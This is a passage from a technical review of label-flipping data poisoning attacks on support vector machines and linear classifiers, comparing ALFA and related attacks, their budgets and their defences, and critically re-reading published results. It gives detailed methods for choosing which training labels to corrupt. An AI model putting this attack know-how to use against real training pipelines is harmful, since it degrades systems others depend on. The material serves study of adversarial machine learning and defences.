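| 5% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| 25% | 27.8% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% | 25.9% | 28.8% |

The correction reduced the error by 4.4 points against 10% alfa-tilt flips on Moon and by 2 points on the digits. It increased the error against distant flips, and at 25% it never helped noticeably. On film reviews, the corrected support vector machine did slightly worse than the plain one at every flip rate from 10% to 40%.

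These conditions favor the correction, because Bal and colleagues set its noise level to match the share of labels they had flipped, which a real defender would not know. But they were also promoting a rival defense. The corrected machine did better on Moon with 5% alfa-tilt flips than with none, so differences of a point or two may not mean much. Bal and colleagues also criticize the correction for assuming that labels flip independently and with equal probability, neither of which is true of an attacker's flips.

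### How ALFA chooses its flips

ALFA replaces the attacker's two-level problem with an easier one. Let $y$ be the correct labels, $z$ the labels after the attack, and $f_y$ and $f_z$ the classifiers trained on each. Write $J(f,z)$ for the quantity that training minimizes, the complexity penalty on $f$ plus $C$ times its total hinge loss on the labels $z$. The attack looks for at most $L$ flips that minimize

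$$J(f_z,z)-J(f_y,z).$$

The attacker wants this difference to be low, which happens when the original classifier fits the attacked labels badly and the retrained one fits them well.

Training already minimizes the first term, so the attacker and defender now both want it small, and the two levels merge into a single minimization over both the flips and the classifier. But nothing in the objective measures the new classifier's error on correct labels. A flexible machine could bend its boundary around a few scattered flips and still classify everything else correctly. The complexity penalty discourages this, because fitting scattered flips takes a more complicated boundary than fitting a cluster of them.

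The merged problem is still hard, since each label is either flipped or not. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first allow fractional flips between 0 and 1 and then alternate between two standard problems:

1. Train an SVM on the correct labels, and record each example's hinge loss under its correct label and under the flipped one.
2. Hold the new classifier fixed and find the flips that minimize the objective. This is a linear program.
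3. Hold the flips fixed and retrain the classifier. This is a quadratic program, essentially ordinary SVM training.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solution settles, then flip the labels with the largest fractions.

If every flip costs the same, the linear program amounts to sorting. Let $m=yf(x)$ be an example's margin, positive when the classifier is right. Flipping its label changes its hinge loss by

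$$h(m)=\max(0,1+m)-\max(0,1-m),$$

which rises with $m$. A flip therefore changes the objective by $C$ times $h(m_{\text{new}})-h(m_{\text{original}})$, and the program takes the flips with the most negative values. These are the examples whose margins have fallen most between the original classifier and the new one.

In step 2 of the first round, there is no new classifier yet, so the algorithm sets the new classifier's losses to zero. The value of each flip is then $-h(m_{\text{original}})$, so ALFA starts with the examples farthest out on the correct side of the boundary. Later rounds replace the ones that turn out badly. Suppose example A had an original margin of 5 and example B a margin of 3, and retraining has brought A to 4 and B to $-0.5$. For A, $h$ falls from 6 to 5, a difference of $-1$, while for B it falls from 4 to $-1$, a difference of $-5$. The next round ranks B ahead of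 A because the boundary has already moved past B, and B's wrong label would now help hold it there.

Neither step can make the objective worse, so the procedure converges, typically after 5 to 10 rounds. For 300 training examples, this took about three seconds. The procedure may not find the best solution, however, and a lower objective does not guarantee a higher test error.

### Twenty flips in a hundred

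Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with random flips and two simple rules. Nearest-first flips the examples closest to the original boundary, like a careless annotator who gets the hard cases wrong. Furthest-first flips the examples farthest from it, like a malicious annotator who mislabels the easy ones. They first drew points in two dimensions, with either a straight line or a parabola separating the classes. They trained on 100 points with 20 labels flipped and tested on 800. Their results were:

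| Pattern and machine | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA | Damage gap for ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% | 19.9 points |
| Line, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% | 28.4 points |
| Parabola, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% | 19.2 points |
| Parabola, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% | 31.4 points |

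ALFA did the most damage in all four cases. It turned the linear machine's boundary on the parabola by almost 90 degrees. The gaps seem to rest on a single random draw in each case, but at 19 points or more they are far too large for an unlucky draw to explain. Flexible boundaries were also easier to damage here, with larger gaps for the RBF machines even though they started from low error.

Two of the authors' remarks fit the table less well. They say random flips hardly change the error, which is true for the line, but on the parabola they added 5.3 points to the linear machine's error and nearly doubled the RBF machine's. They also call nearest-first the least effective strategy. It did less damage than furthest-first and ALFA in all four cases, but random flips did even less in three of them. Two of those three differences are under a point and could be chance, since 800 test examples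 give a standard error of about 1 point when the error is near 10%. The third, 6.9% against 1.9%, is too large to be chance.

### Budget ratios on ten real datasets

For the real data, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert sampled equal numbers from two classes in each of ten public datasets. For four of them, with 200 training examples, the strategies had to flip these shares of the labels to reach 50% test error:

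| Dataset | Kernel | Random | Furthest-first | ALFA | Budget ratio, furthest-first | Budget ratio, ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | Linear | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| covtype | Linear | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| satimage | Linear | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| dna | Linear | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| a9a | RBF | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
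| covtype | RBF | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| satimage | RBF | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| dna | RBF | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Across all ten datasets, ALFA's ratio with a linear kernel ranges from just under 1 to 2.4, with a median of 1.6. With an RBF kernel, it ranges from 1.9 to 3.5, with a median of 2.5. An attacker who aims for 50% error therefore saves around a third to two thirds of the flips. This advantage is much smaller than the gaps on synthetic data suggest, partly because the ratio has a ceiling at 50% error.

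With the RBF kernel, ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies in all 30 combinations of dataset and training size (100, 200 or 300 examples). With the linear kernel, it needs the fewest in only 14 of 30, although the paper claims the advantage for both kernels. Furthest-first needs the fewest in 12, ties with ALFA in two, and loses to random flips in the remaining two, both on dna.

This also weakens an argument Xiao, Xiao and Eckert make for ALFA. They reject choosing flips from the current classifier alone, because every flip changes the classifier. Furthest-first chooses flips this way and is still competitive against linear machines. ALFA starts from nearly the same flips, so its later rounds must sometimes improve the objective while making the attack worse at reaching 50% error. An attacker could avoid this by training one more model, on the furthest-first flips, and keeping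 whichever set of flips does more damage on held-out data.

On dna with a linear kernel, chosen flips were no better than random ones at raising the error to 50%. With 100 examples, this took flipping 43.4% of the labels at random, or 47.8% with ALFA. With 300 examples, the figures were nearly equal, at 43.5% and 43.2%. With an RBF kernel, the ratio of random to ALFA flips on the same dataset was 2.4, so the labels themselves are not unusually resistant to attack.

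The number of features is a plausible cause. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues list 124 features for dna, 51 for acoustic and seismic, and 23 for ijcnn1. In the worked example, more features per training example lowered the budget ratio, because random flips became more harmful. But this can't be the only cause, because acoustic and seismic have the same number of features but linear ratios of 2.4 and 1.4.

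Comparing the three training sizes gives better evidence, because each dataset keeps the same features while the number of examples grows. From 100 to 300 examples, ALFA's ratio for linear machines rose on nine of the ten datasets, and the median went from 1.3 to 1.7. On satimage it went from 1.4 to 2.1. In the larger sets, random flips needed a slightly larger share of the labels, and ALFA usually needed a smaller one. The paper describes the share for linear machines as roughly stable, which fits a9a but not satimage, where ALFA's share fell from 32.2% to 22.3%. With the RBF kernel, the shares rose for both kinds of flips, but the ratio still increased on nine datasets, so more data protected these machines better from random flips than from chosen ones.

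### Why furthest-first can pass 50%

Nearest-first was weaker than random flipping in all 60 combinations of dataset, kernel and size. On a9a with a linear kernel and 200 examples, it had to flip 72.2% of the training labels to reach 50% error.

The explanation is a symmetry between the two simple rules. If every training label is reversed, an SVM learns the same boundary with its two sides exchanged, and an error of 10% becomes 90%. Flipping the nearest 70% of the labels gives the same training set as reversing all of them and then restoring the furthest 30%. So if $E_N(p)$ and $E_F(p)$ are the test errors after nearest-first and furthest-first flips of a share $p$,

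$$E_N(p)=1-E_F(1-p).$$

If furthest-first reaches 50% error at a budget of 30%, nearest-first must reach it at 70%, so the two budgets should add up to 100%. In the published results for linear machines, they add up to between 94% and 100% on all ten datasets with 200 examples.

| Dataset and kernel | Furthest-first | Nearest-first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| satimage, linear | 29.8% | 70.3% | 100.1% |
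| covtype, linear | 24.6% | 74.4% | 99.0% |
| letter, RBF | 14.1% | 84.4% | 98.5% |
| covtype, RBF | 4.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% |
| acoustic, RBF | 10.2% | 36.8% | 47.0% |

The symmetry also shows why furthest-first can push error well above 50%. A machine that has 30% error after the nearest half of its labels is flipped must have 70% error after the furthest half is flipped. The machine learns which side belongs to which class from the distant examples, so once enough of them have wrong labels, it learns the classes the wrong way round, as in the worked example. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert observed this reversal with the RBF kernel on a9a, connect-4 and letter, with at most 60 of 200 labels flipped.

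They count this against furthest-first, because a classifier with more than 50% error regains predictive power, and they credit ALFA with holding the machines at 50% by anticipating how the machines react. But the paper defines the attacker's goal as maximal classification error, which makes 60% a better result than 50%, and ALFA's objective doesn't include a 50% target either. A defender with a small set of trusted labels could detect the reversal and swap the two answers, but without that check, a spam filter that is wrong more often than right does more harm than one that guesses.

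### Small budgets against weak classifiers

The RBF results for covtype, which look like the most powerful attack in the paper, are suspicious. ALFA reached 50% error by flipping 2.2% of 200 labels, between four and five examples, but random flips needed only 6.6%, about 13 examples. Flipping so few labels at random shouldn't reduce a working classifier to guessing.

The machine was probably performing close to chance before the attack. The published curves for covtype, connect-4 and ijcnn1 with an RBF kernel have vertical axes that begin at 35% error, which suggests that the clean error was at least that high. If so, the attack on covtype added at most 15 points. On dna with the same kernel, the axis begins at zero. ALFA needed 34 flips there instead of four or five, but it probably raised the error by more than 40 points. Covtype would look far more vulnerable than dna if they were ranked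 by the number of flips needed to reach 50% error, but much of that difference comes from their error rates before the attack.

The sums in the last table support this reading, because they fall far short of 100% on covtype and acoustic with the RBF kernel. By the symmetry, furthest-first reached 50% error on acoustic at a budget of about 10% and was at 50% again at about 63%. A machine whose error passes straight through 50% as its predictions reverse, as on letter, would be at 50% only once. More likely, the error on acoustic stayed near 50% over a wide range of budgets because the machine had learned almost nothing that the flips could reverse.

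An RBF kernel that is too narrow for the data could have this effect. Test examples would be dissimilar to every training example, so the machine would give nearly all of them the same answer, set by the constant $b$. On a balanced test set this means 50% error, and a few flips could be enough to cause it by upsetting the balance of the training classes. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert give a similar explanation, that training examples lie sparsely in the kernel's feature space, so a single flip can move the boundary a long way. Both explanations fit the finding that larger training sets raised the share of flips needed. The paper reports no tuning of the kernel width.

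The way the paper records the 50% point may lower the numbers further. With 200 training labels, one flip is 0.5%, yet the published shares include values such as 43.7%. This suggests that the shares are averages of the points where each of the 60 runs first reached 50% error, unless they were interpolated between budgets. A single run's error fluctuates, so it can reach 50% well before the average curve does, especially if it starts at 40%. This would lower the shares for random flips more than those for ALFA, because the error from random flips rises more slowly and stays near 50% for longer. The true budget ratios for the weakest machines could therefore be higher than the published shares imply, even though the damage gap in those cases cannot have been large.

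## Seven ways of choosing flips, tested on the same data

Some of the SVMs that looked most fragile in the 2012 experiments were probably close to guessing before anyone flipped a label. In 2015, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tuned their SVMs on real data before attacking them, and compared seven ways of choosing flips. Three are the simple rules from 2012: random, nearest-first and farthest-first. The other four are designed attacks, each of which raises a substitute for test error because the attacker cannot compute test error itself.

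| Attack | What it tries to raise | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| ALFA | How much better the new classifier fits the flipped labels than the old one does | Alternates between choosing flips and retraining |
| alfa-cr | Complexity penalty plus hinge loss on the correct labels | Gradient ascent on fractional labels |
| alfa-tilt | Angle between the old and new boundaries | Tries many random hyperplanes |
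| Correlated clusters | Errors on the training examples, judged by their correct labels | Grows several sets of flips and prunes the worst |

### Fractional labels and gradient ascent

The attack alfa-cr (the letters stand for continuous relaxation) works on the two-level problem that ALFA sidesteps. If $f_z$ is the machine trained on labels $z$, with weights $\alpha$, the attack looks for the $z$ that maximizes

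$$\tfrac12\alpha^\top Q\alpha+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_if_z(x_i)\big).$$

The first term is the complexity penalty of the retrained machine, and the second is its hinge loss on the correct labels $y$. The attack can't use a gradient to choose labels that can only be $-1$ or $+1$, so it lets each $z_i$ take any value in an interval. Example $i$ has weight $z_i\alpha_i$ in the classifier, and the size of this weight can't exceed $C|z_i|$. As $z_i$ moves from 1 to $-1$, that limit falls to zero and then rises again, and the weight changes sign.

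The gradient has to account for retraining, because $\alpha$ and the constant $b$ change with the labels. For this Xiao, Biggio and colleagues adapted a technique from Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines*, who had used gradient ascent to construct malicious training examples. After a small enough change in one label $z_\ell$, examples outside the margin still have weight 0 and those that violate it still have weight $C$, so only the weights $\alpha_s$ of the examples exactly on the margin can move, along with $b$. They have to move in a way that keeps those examples on the margin and keeps the labels, multiplied by their weights, adding up to zero:

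$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial z_\ell}+z_s\frac{\partial b}{\partial z_\ell}=-\big(\alpha_\ell\,z_s\circ K_{s\ell}+f_z(x_\ell)\,e_\ell\big),\qquad z_s^\top\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial z_\ell}=-\alpha_\ell.$$

Here $K_{s\ell}$ holds the similarities between example $\ell$ and the examples on the margin, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The vector $e_\ell$ has a 1 in example $\ell$'s place if that example is on the margin, and is zero otherwise. Solving these linear equations predicts how the machine will respond to the change.

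The attack takes a small step uphill, clips the labels to the allowed interval, retrains, and saves the best labels so far. At regular intervals, it ranks the labels by how far they have moved from their correct values and fully flips the top ones, increasing the number flipped by one each time until it reaches the budget.

These equations imply a limitation that the paper doesn't discuss. For an example outside the margin, $\alpha_\ell$ and $e_\ell$ are both zero, so the right-hand sides and the gradient are zero too. The first step therefore changes only the labels of support vectors. If an example has a score of 3, the machine doesn't change until the label falls to 1/3, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't start lowering the label. The attack can change such labels only after other flips have shifted the boundary and turned those examples into support vectors. Gradient ascent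 can also stop at a local maximum, as it could in the 2012 attack on features.

### Measuring the turn of the boundary

For alfa-tilt, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues kept the part of the Biggio heuristic that generates candidates, which mostly flips confident examples on matching sides of a random hyperplane. But instead of keeping the candidate set with the highest test error, the new version keeps the one that turns the boundary most, as measured by the angle $\theta$ between the weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ before and after the flips:

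$$\cos\theta=\frac{w^\top w'}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|}.$$

The attack can compute this from kernel values alone, even in the RBF kernel's feature space, and it needs no test examples. (The published formula tells the attacker to maximize the cosine, which would pick the set that turned the boundary least. This is presumably a slip, since the text describes forcing the hyperplane to rotate as much as possible.)

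The argument for using the angle relies on an earlier result that assumes data spread uniformly through feature space. If the data look the same in every direction and both boundaries pass through the center, the two classifiers disagree on a share $\theta/180^\circ$ of all points. A turn of 26 degrees would then change 14% of the predictions. But most classification datasets have fewer points near the boundary than uniformly spread data would. In the worked example with two normal classes, a 26-degree turn raised the error by only 2.5 percentage points. The angle also doesn't measure damage from a boundary that shifts sideways without turning.

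### Sets of flips that work together

A single wrong label in a crowd of correct ones may not change any of an SVM's predictions, and a second one nearby may not either, although ten together could capture the whole neighbourhood. Correlated clusters is an attempt to find such groups. It begins with a small population of sets, each containing one random flip, and then repeats the following steps:

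1. For each new set, pick about $L$ training labels at random, where $L$ is the budget. Train a machine for each one to see what changing that label as well would do, and count the errors on the training examples under their correct labels.
2. Make the most damaging of all the changes tested so far, and add the result to the population as a new set.
3. If the new set has more than $L$ flips, undo the one whose removal costs the attacker least.
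4. Discard the worst set in the population.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attack returns the best set of flips it has found. Because it can undo flips and keeps several candidate sets at once, it is less likely than a plain greedy search to get stuck with a poor early choice. But it still adds flips one at a time, so it can miss a group of flips that have no effect until all of them are made.

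This is also the only one of the four attacks that counts errors directly, so any advantage it has could come from that objective as much as from the search. It also takes more computing time than ALFA. With a budget of 100 flips, each round takes about 100 training runs, while ALFA usually settles after 5 to 10 rounds with one training run each.

### Twenty flips in two hundred

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues first used two-dimensional data that a straight line or a parabola separates perfectly. They flipped 20 of the 200 training labels (10%) and tested on 800 other points. They set $C=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ after preliminary experiments.

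| Flips | Line, linear SVM | Line, RBF SVM | Parabola, linear SVM | Parabola, RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25% | 2.25% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Random, best of 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 25.75% | 5.875% |
| Nearest-first | 4.125% | 6.25% | 25% | 6% |
| Farthest-first | 4.875% | 2.375% | 26.75% | 2.875% |
| ALFA | 4.875% | 10.375% | 27.5% | 14.625% |
| alfa-cr | 8% | 14.5% | 26.875% | 13.125% |
| alfa-tilt | 5.125% | 16.375% | 25% | 8.625% |
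| Correlated clusters | 10% | 11.875% | 27.5% | 21.75% |

The largest effect is on the parabola with an RBF kernel, where correlated clusters raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. Random flips raised it to 5.875%, about 16 points lower. The random figure is the worst of ten draws. Using the average draw instead would widen the gap by at most about 3.4 points, to 19.25, assuming that random flips don't bring the average error below 2.5%.

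For weaker attacks, the result can depend on whether the baseline is the most damaging random draw or the average one. ALFA and alfa-tilt both did less damage to the linear machine on the line dataset than the most damaging random draw. The average random draw could have left the error anywhere between 2.25% and 5.5%, so it is unclear from these figures whether either attack did more damage than the average draw.

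No attack was best in every test. On the line with an RBF kernel, alfa-tilt did the most damage, but on the parabola it did the least of the four designed attacks. Running only ALFA on the parabola would have shown a gap of 8.75 points instead of 15.9. Even correlated clusters may have missed sets of flips that do more damage.

The gaps are smaller than in 2012, when ALFA raised a linear machine's error on a similar pattern from 1.8% to 21.8%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert flipped 20 of 100 labels in that test, twice the share flipped here. Halving the budget could plausibly shrink the gap a lot, since in the worked example going from 20% to 10% cut it from 20 points to 2.5. But the budget may not explain the whole difference, because the datasets also differ and each table seems to rest on one training sample per pattern.

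The budget probably also explains why no attack added more than 2 points to the linear machine's error on the parabola. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the high error before the attack, which left little room for more. But the machine tested in 2012 started with 23.5% error on its own parabola, and ALFA raised that to 48%.

### Tuned machines on five real datasets

For the real-data experiments, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues drew 500 training examples from each of five public datasets: dna, acoustic, seismic, ijcnn1 and splice. They chose $C$ and $\gamma$ by five-fold cross-validation, which gave values of $\gamma$ between 0.0078 and 0.25 and widely varying values of $C$. They then flipped up to 20% of the training labels and measured error on a separate set of 500 examples. They apparently did not retune $C$ and $\gamma$ after the flips.

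With 20% of the labels flipped, according to the paper, all four designed attacks "almost achieve an error rate of 50%", while the three simple rules "hardly achieve an error rate of 30%", a gap of around 20 points. This claim names no dataset or kernel, and it is too strong if it is meant to cover all ten combinations. The paper's more specific results are that correlated clusters came close to 50% on dna and seismic with an RBF kernel, and that ALFA and alfa-tilt did similarly well on acoustic and ijcnn1. The designed attacks beat the simple rules on "most" of the datasets, and farthest-first did "rather well" against linear machines.

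The error rates appear only as curves, not in a table. All ten vertical axes extend to 60%, so any of the plots could show errors near 50%, but the clean error rates differ. On acoustic with a linear kernel, the axis labels start at 20%, which suggests that the machine made many mistakes before the attack and that the flips added perhaps 30 points at most. The error bars show half a standard deviation, so differences between attacks look more reliable than they would with bars of the usual length.

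The 2012 results give another reason to read the claim narrowly. On dna with a linear kernel, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert needed to flip at least 43% of the labels with ALFA before the error reached 50%. If 20% was enough in 2015, tuning $C$ from 1 down to 0.0078 would have made the machine far more fragile. This is possible, because a small $C$, like the 2011 kernel correction, moves the machine toward the averaging classifier. But the 2015 authors single out the RBF kernel when they report errors near 50% on dna.

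With that kernel, the two papers agree well. In 2012, ALFA needed to flip 19.2% of 300 labels to reach 50% error, and in 2015, correlated clusters got close to 50% with 20% flips. Tuning the machine therefore did not remove its vulnerability. On seismic, the 2012 machine looked much weaker, reaching 50% error when ALFA flipped 9.6% of 300 labels. The tuned machine seems to have withstood more flips, even against a stronger attack. That fits the earlier suspicion that the 2012 settings suited some datasets poorly, although the larger training set would also have helped.

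### Why a bounded kernel gives no protection

An RBF kernel never exceeds 1, however far out an example lies, while a linear kernel grows without limit. Robust statistics offers a reason to expect that this makes RBF machines safer. The influence function measures how fast the trained classifier changes as a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of the data distribution $P$ moves to a single point $(x,y)$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x,y)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{f_{(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\delta_{(x,y)}}-f_P}{\varepsilon},$$

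where $\delta_{(x,y)}$ puts all its probability on that point. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, gave conditions under which this function exists and has an upper bound for methods such as SVMs and kernel logistic regression. A bounded kernel helps to meet them. For regression, *Consistency and robustness for convex risk minimization* contains a related result, in which the kernel and the loss together determine whether a method is robust.

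Xiao, Biggio and colleagues write that their results "somehow" contradict this theory. The fairest comparison is on the line dataset, where both machines started from 2.25% error. All four designed attacks did more damage to the RBF machine, whose worst error was 16.375%, compared with 10% for the linear machine. The researchers suggest that a curved boundary may be easier to bend with well-placed flips, but they found that both kernels behaved similarly on the real datasets. There is therefore better evidence that an RBF kernel fails to protect against label flips than that it increases the damage.

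This doesn't contradict the theory. According to the paper, a bounded kernel limits an attacker who can move an example's features arbitrarily far, but a label flipper can't move them at all. Because the features are fixed, even a linear kernel is bounded on the training set.

A bounded influence can also be large. Suppose an example has the full weight $C$ both before and after its label changes, and the other weights and the constant stay the same. The flip then changes the score at distance $r$ by $2Ce^{-\gamma r^2}$. With the synthetic settings, that is 2 at the example itself, enough to turn a score of 1 into $-1$, and about 1.2 at a distance of 1. Twenty flips close together could change a score by nearly 40, so the bound offers no protection when the margin is 1. The influence function also describes the effect of an infinitesimal share of bad data, while the attacker here controls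 10% or 20%.

### The disagreement over farthest-first

On the synthetic data, farthest-first had almost no effect on RBF machines, causing one additional error among 800 test points on the line and three on the parabola. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also found it "not very effective" against RBF machines on the real datasets, and concluded that flips far from the boundary may not generally affect non-linear SVMs.

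Three of the same researchers, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, had found nearly the opposite in 2012, and the later paper doesn't mention the difference. In their tests, farthest-first flips had added about 23 points to the RBF machine's error on the line and 8 on the parabola. On the ten real datasets, they needed fewer farthest-first flips than random ones to bring an RBF machine to 50% error in all 30 combinations of dataset and training size.

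| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic flips | 20 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| Synthetic $C$ and $\gamma$ | 1, not stated | 1, 0.5 |
| Real training sets | 100 to 300 examples, balanced classes | 500 examples, drawn at random |
| RBF settings on real data | $C=1$, $\gamma$ not stated | Both cross-validated |
| Largest budget on real data | As many flips as 50% error required | 20% |

The budget is a likely cause of the difference on synthetic data. In 2012, 20 of 100 labels were wrong, and in 2015, 20 of 200 were. With 10% flips, the error rose by much less than 10 points, so the machine must have still classified correctly around most of the flipped examples. With 20% flips on the line, the error rose by 23 points, more than the share of wrong labels. Flips may have to reach a certain local density before the machine fits them, after which they can shift more of the boundary.

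Kernel width could matter just as much. With $\gamma=0.5$, an example three units from the boundary has a similarity of only 0.01 to points on it, so even 20 such flips would barely move the boundary directly. A wider kernel would let distant examples move it, as they do in a linear machine. Without the 2012 value of $\gamma$, we can't tell from the two papers which cause mattered more.

On the real data, part of the conflict disappears when the budgets are lined up. Farthest-first needed 32.6% of 300 labels to reach 50% error on dna in 2012 and 20.4% on ijcnn1, so it would not be expected to get there by 20% in 2015. The clear disagreements are on acoustic and seismic, where it had needed only 13.7% and 16.4%. Those shares had been rising with the size of the training set:

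| Farthest-first flips for 50% error, RBF | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 4.1% | 10.2% | 13.7% |
| seismic | 6.4% | 13.5% | 16.4% |

If the rise continued, they could be close to 20% at 500 examples. The error would still be well above the 30% that the simple rules hardly reached in 2015. The remaining difference may come from tuning, if the 2012 machines were already near chance. Class balance may also contribute, because a random sample keeps any imbalance in the original dataset, which changes what 50% error means. Running farthest-first at 10% and 20% budgets on the same data, with several kernel widths, would separate most of these explanations.

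## Greedy and gradient-chosen flips against linear classifiers

Most of the designed attacks on SVMs rank flips by a proxy for test error, such as the angle of the boundary or the loss on the training examples. Paudice and colleagues attacked a linear classifier using a more direct measure, the classifier's loss on held-out data after retraining.

### Flipping one label at a time

Their attack is a greedy search. It retrains the classifier with each training label flipped in turn, permanently flips the one that most raises the average hinge loss on a validation set, and repeats until the budget runs out.

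Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 training runs. The method is too slow for large datasets. Flipping 20% of the labels on all 13,007 MNIST images of 1s and 7s would mean 2,601 flips and about 30 million training runs, each on 130 times as much data.

The computation this requires probably explains why Paudice and colleagues trained on only 100 examples. They used three public datasets: BreastCancer (30 features), the MNIST 1s and 7s (784) and Spambase, a collection of emails (54). For each dataset they made ten random splits, with 100 examples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. The victim model minimized the hinge loss in 100 passes over the data and had no constant term, so its boundary ran through the origin.

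In Paudice and colleagues' experiments, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average test error by 2.8 on BreastCancer, 6.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on Spambase. A larger factor doesn't necessarily mean a larger increase in percentage points. For example, a sixfold increase from 1% error would add 5 points, while a 2.8-fold increase from 10% would add 18. The paper shows the error rates only as curves.

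They also plot no random baseline, and no later study appears to have run greedy and random flips side by side on a linear classifier, so it is unknown how much more damage this attack does than random flips. The gap could be much smaller than the factors suggest, because random flips do real harm when there are many features per training example. Suppose the averaging classifier from the worked example has 784 features, 100 training examples and a clean error of 2%. By the same formulas, 20 random flips raise its error to about 6.6%, a factor of 3.3, and flipping the 20 examples farthest out along $\mu$ raises it to about 13.6%, a factor of 6.8. Random flips alone could therefore account for much of a sixfold increase. Their share is probably lower for real images, where neighboring pixels are strongly correlated and the data behave as if they had fewer features.

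Bal and colleagues later reran the greedy attack on the synthetic Moon data, again without a random baseline. Their results do allow a comparison with other designed attacks on an SVM with an RBF kernel, which had 3.2% error before any flips:

| Labels flipped | Greedy | ALFA | alfa-tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| 25% | 17.8% | 25.0% | 27.8% |

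The greedy attack did the least damage at every budget, and almost none at 5%. This is probably partly because it adds flips one at a time, so it can miss groups of flips that do harm only together. If the search retrained a linear classifier, as in the original attack, it may also have done less damage because it chose flips using a different kind of model from the one attacked. The greedy results probably underestimate the worst case.

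*Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) provides the closest substitute for the missing baseline, though its main victim is a small neural network. Its attack, Falfa, adapts ALFA's objective to models trained with cross-entropy loss, which logistic regression also uses. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 point under random flips and 7.6 points under Falfa across ten datasets. On breast cancer data with the same 30 features, it fell by 2.5 and 9.1 points. Clean accuracy there averaged 95%, so random flips multiplied the error by about 1.5 and Falfa by about 2.8. The paper also reports accuracy drops for ALFA, but it ran that attack with an RBF SVM, so subtracting the random-flip drops from them may mix results from two victim models.

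Cleaning the labels before training can narrow the gap. Paudice and colleagues replaced each training label with the most common one among its nearest neighbors. With 20% greedy flips, this brought the error back to about its clean level on BreastCancer and Spambase and close to it on MNIST. The method depends on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones nearby. In Bal and colleagues' test on the MNIST 1s and 7s, it kept an RBF machine at 97.8% accuracy with 10% alfa-tilt flips. With 25% flips, accuracy fell to 52.6%, worse than the 71.3% without relabeling.

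### New flips at every training step

The greedy search has to retrain because a flip's effect on the final classifier depends on the other flips. Within a single step of training, logistic regression is much simpler. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the gradient of its loss over $N$ examples is

$$\nabla L(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\big)x_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability. Flipping label $i$ changes this gradient by $x_i/N$ in one direction or the other, whatever else the attacker flips. The attacker can therefore score each flip separately and take the best ones, just as in the rare certification problems where sorting the labels is enough.

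El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* uses this fact. Let $\Delta$ be the direction in which correct labels would move $w$. Changing a label from 0 to 1 works against that movement when $\Delta^\top x_i$ is negative, and changing it from 1 to 0 does so when the product is positive. The attack computes these products at every epoch (pass over the data) and flips labels to push $w$ against $\Delta$.

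El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi claim that the choice is optimal at each step, but their printed algorithm sorts by $\Delta^\top x_i$ instead of its absolute value. With a small budget, it would select only examples with strongly negative products and change 0s to 1s, even if changing some 1s to 0s did more harm. If the experiments followed the printed version, they may have underestimated the attack.

The tests used two-class problems from MNIST (0 against 1) and from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs (airplanes against cars). Flipping 0.1% of the labels per epoch lowered accuracy by around 6%, and flipping up to 25% was enough to reduce the model to chance. With all ten classes, flipping 5% lowered accuracy by between 10% and 19%.

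The attacker could change more labels than these budgets suggest. Training ran for 200 epochs, and the attacker started each one with correct labels and a new random subset to work on. A budget of 0.1% per epoch could therefore affect up to 20% of the labels at some point during training. The experiments had no random baseline, but random flips that change every epoch would largely average out, so most of the 6% loss at the smallest budget is probably damage that random flips would not have caused.

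One of their comparisons comes close to measuring how much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip. With the total number of flips fixed, the attacker can flip either a large share of a small random subset or a small share of a large one. The attack did more damage with the large subset, which offers more labels to choose from.

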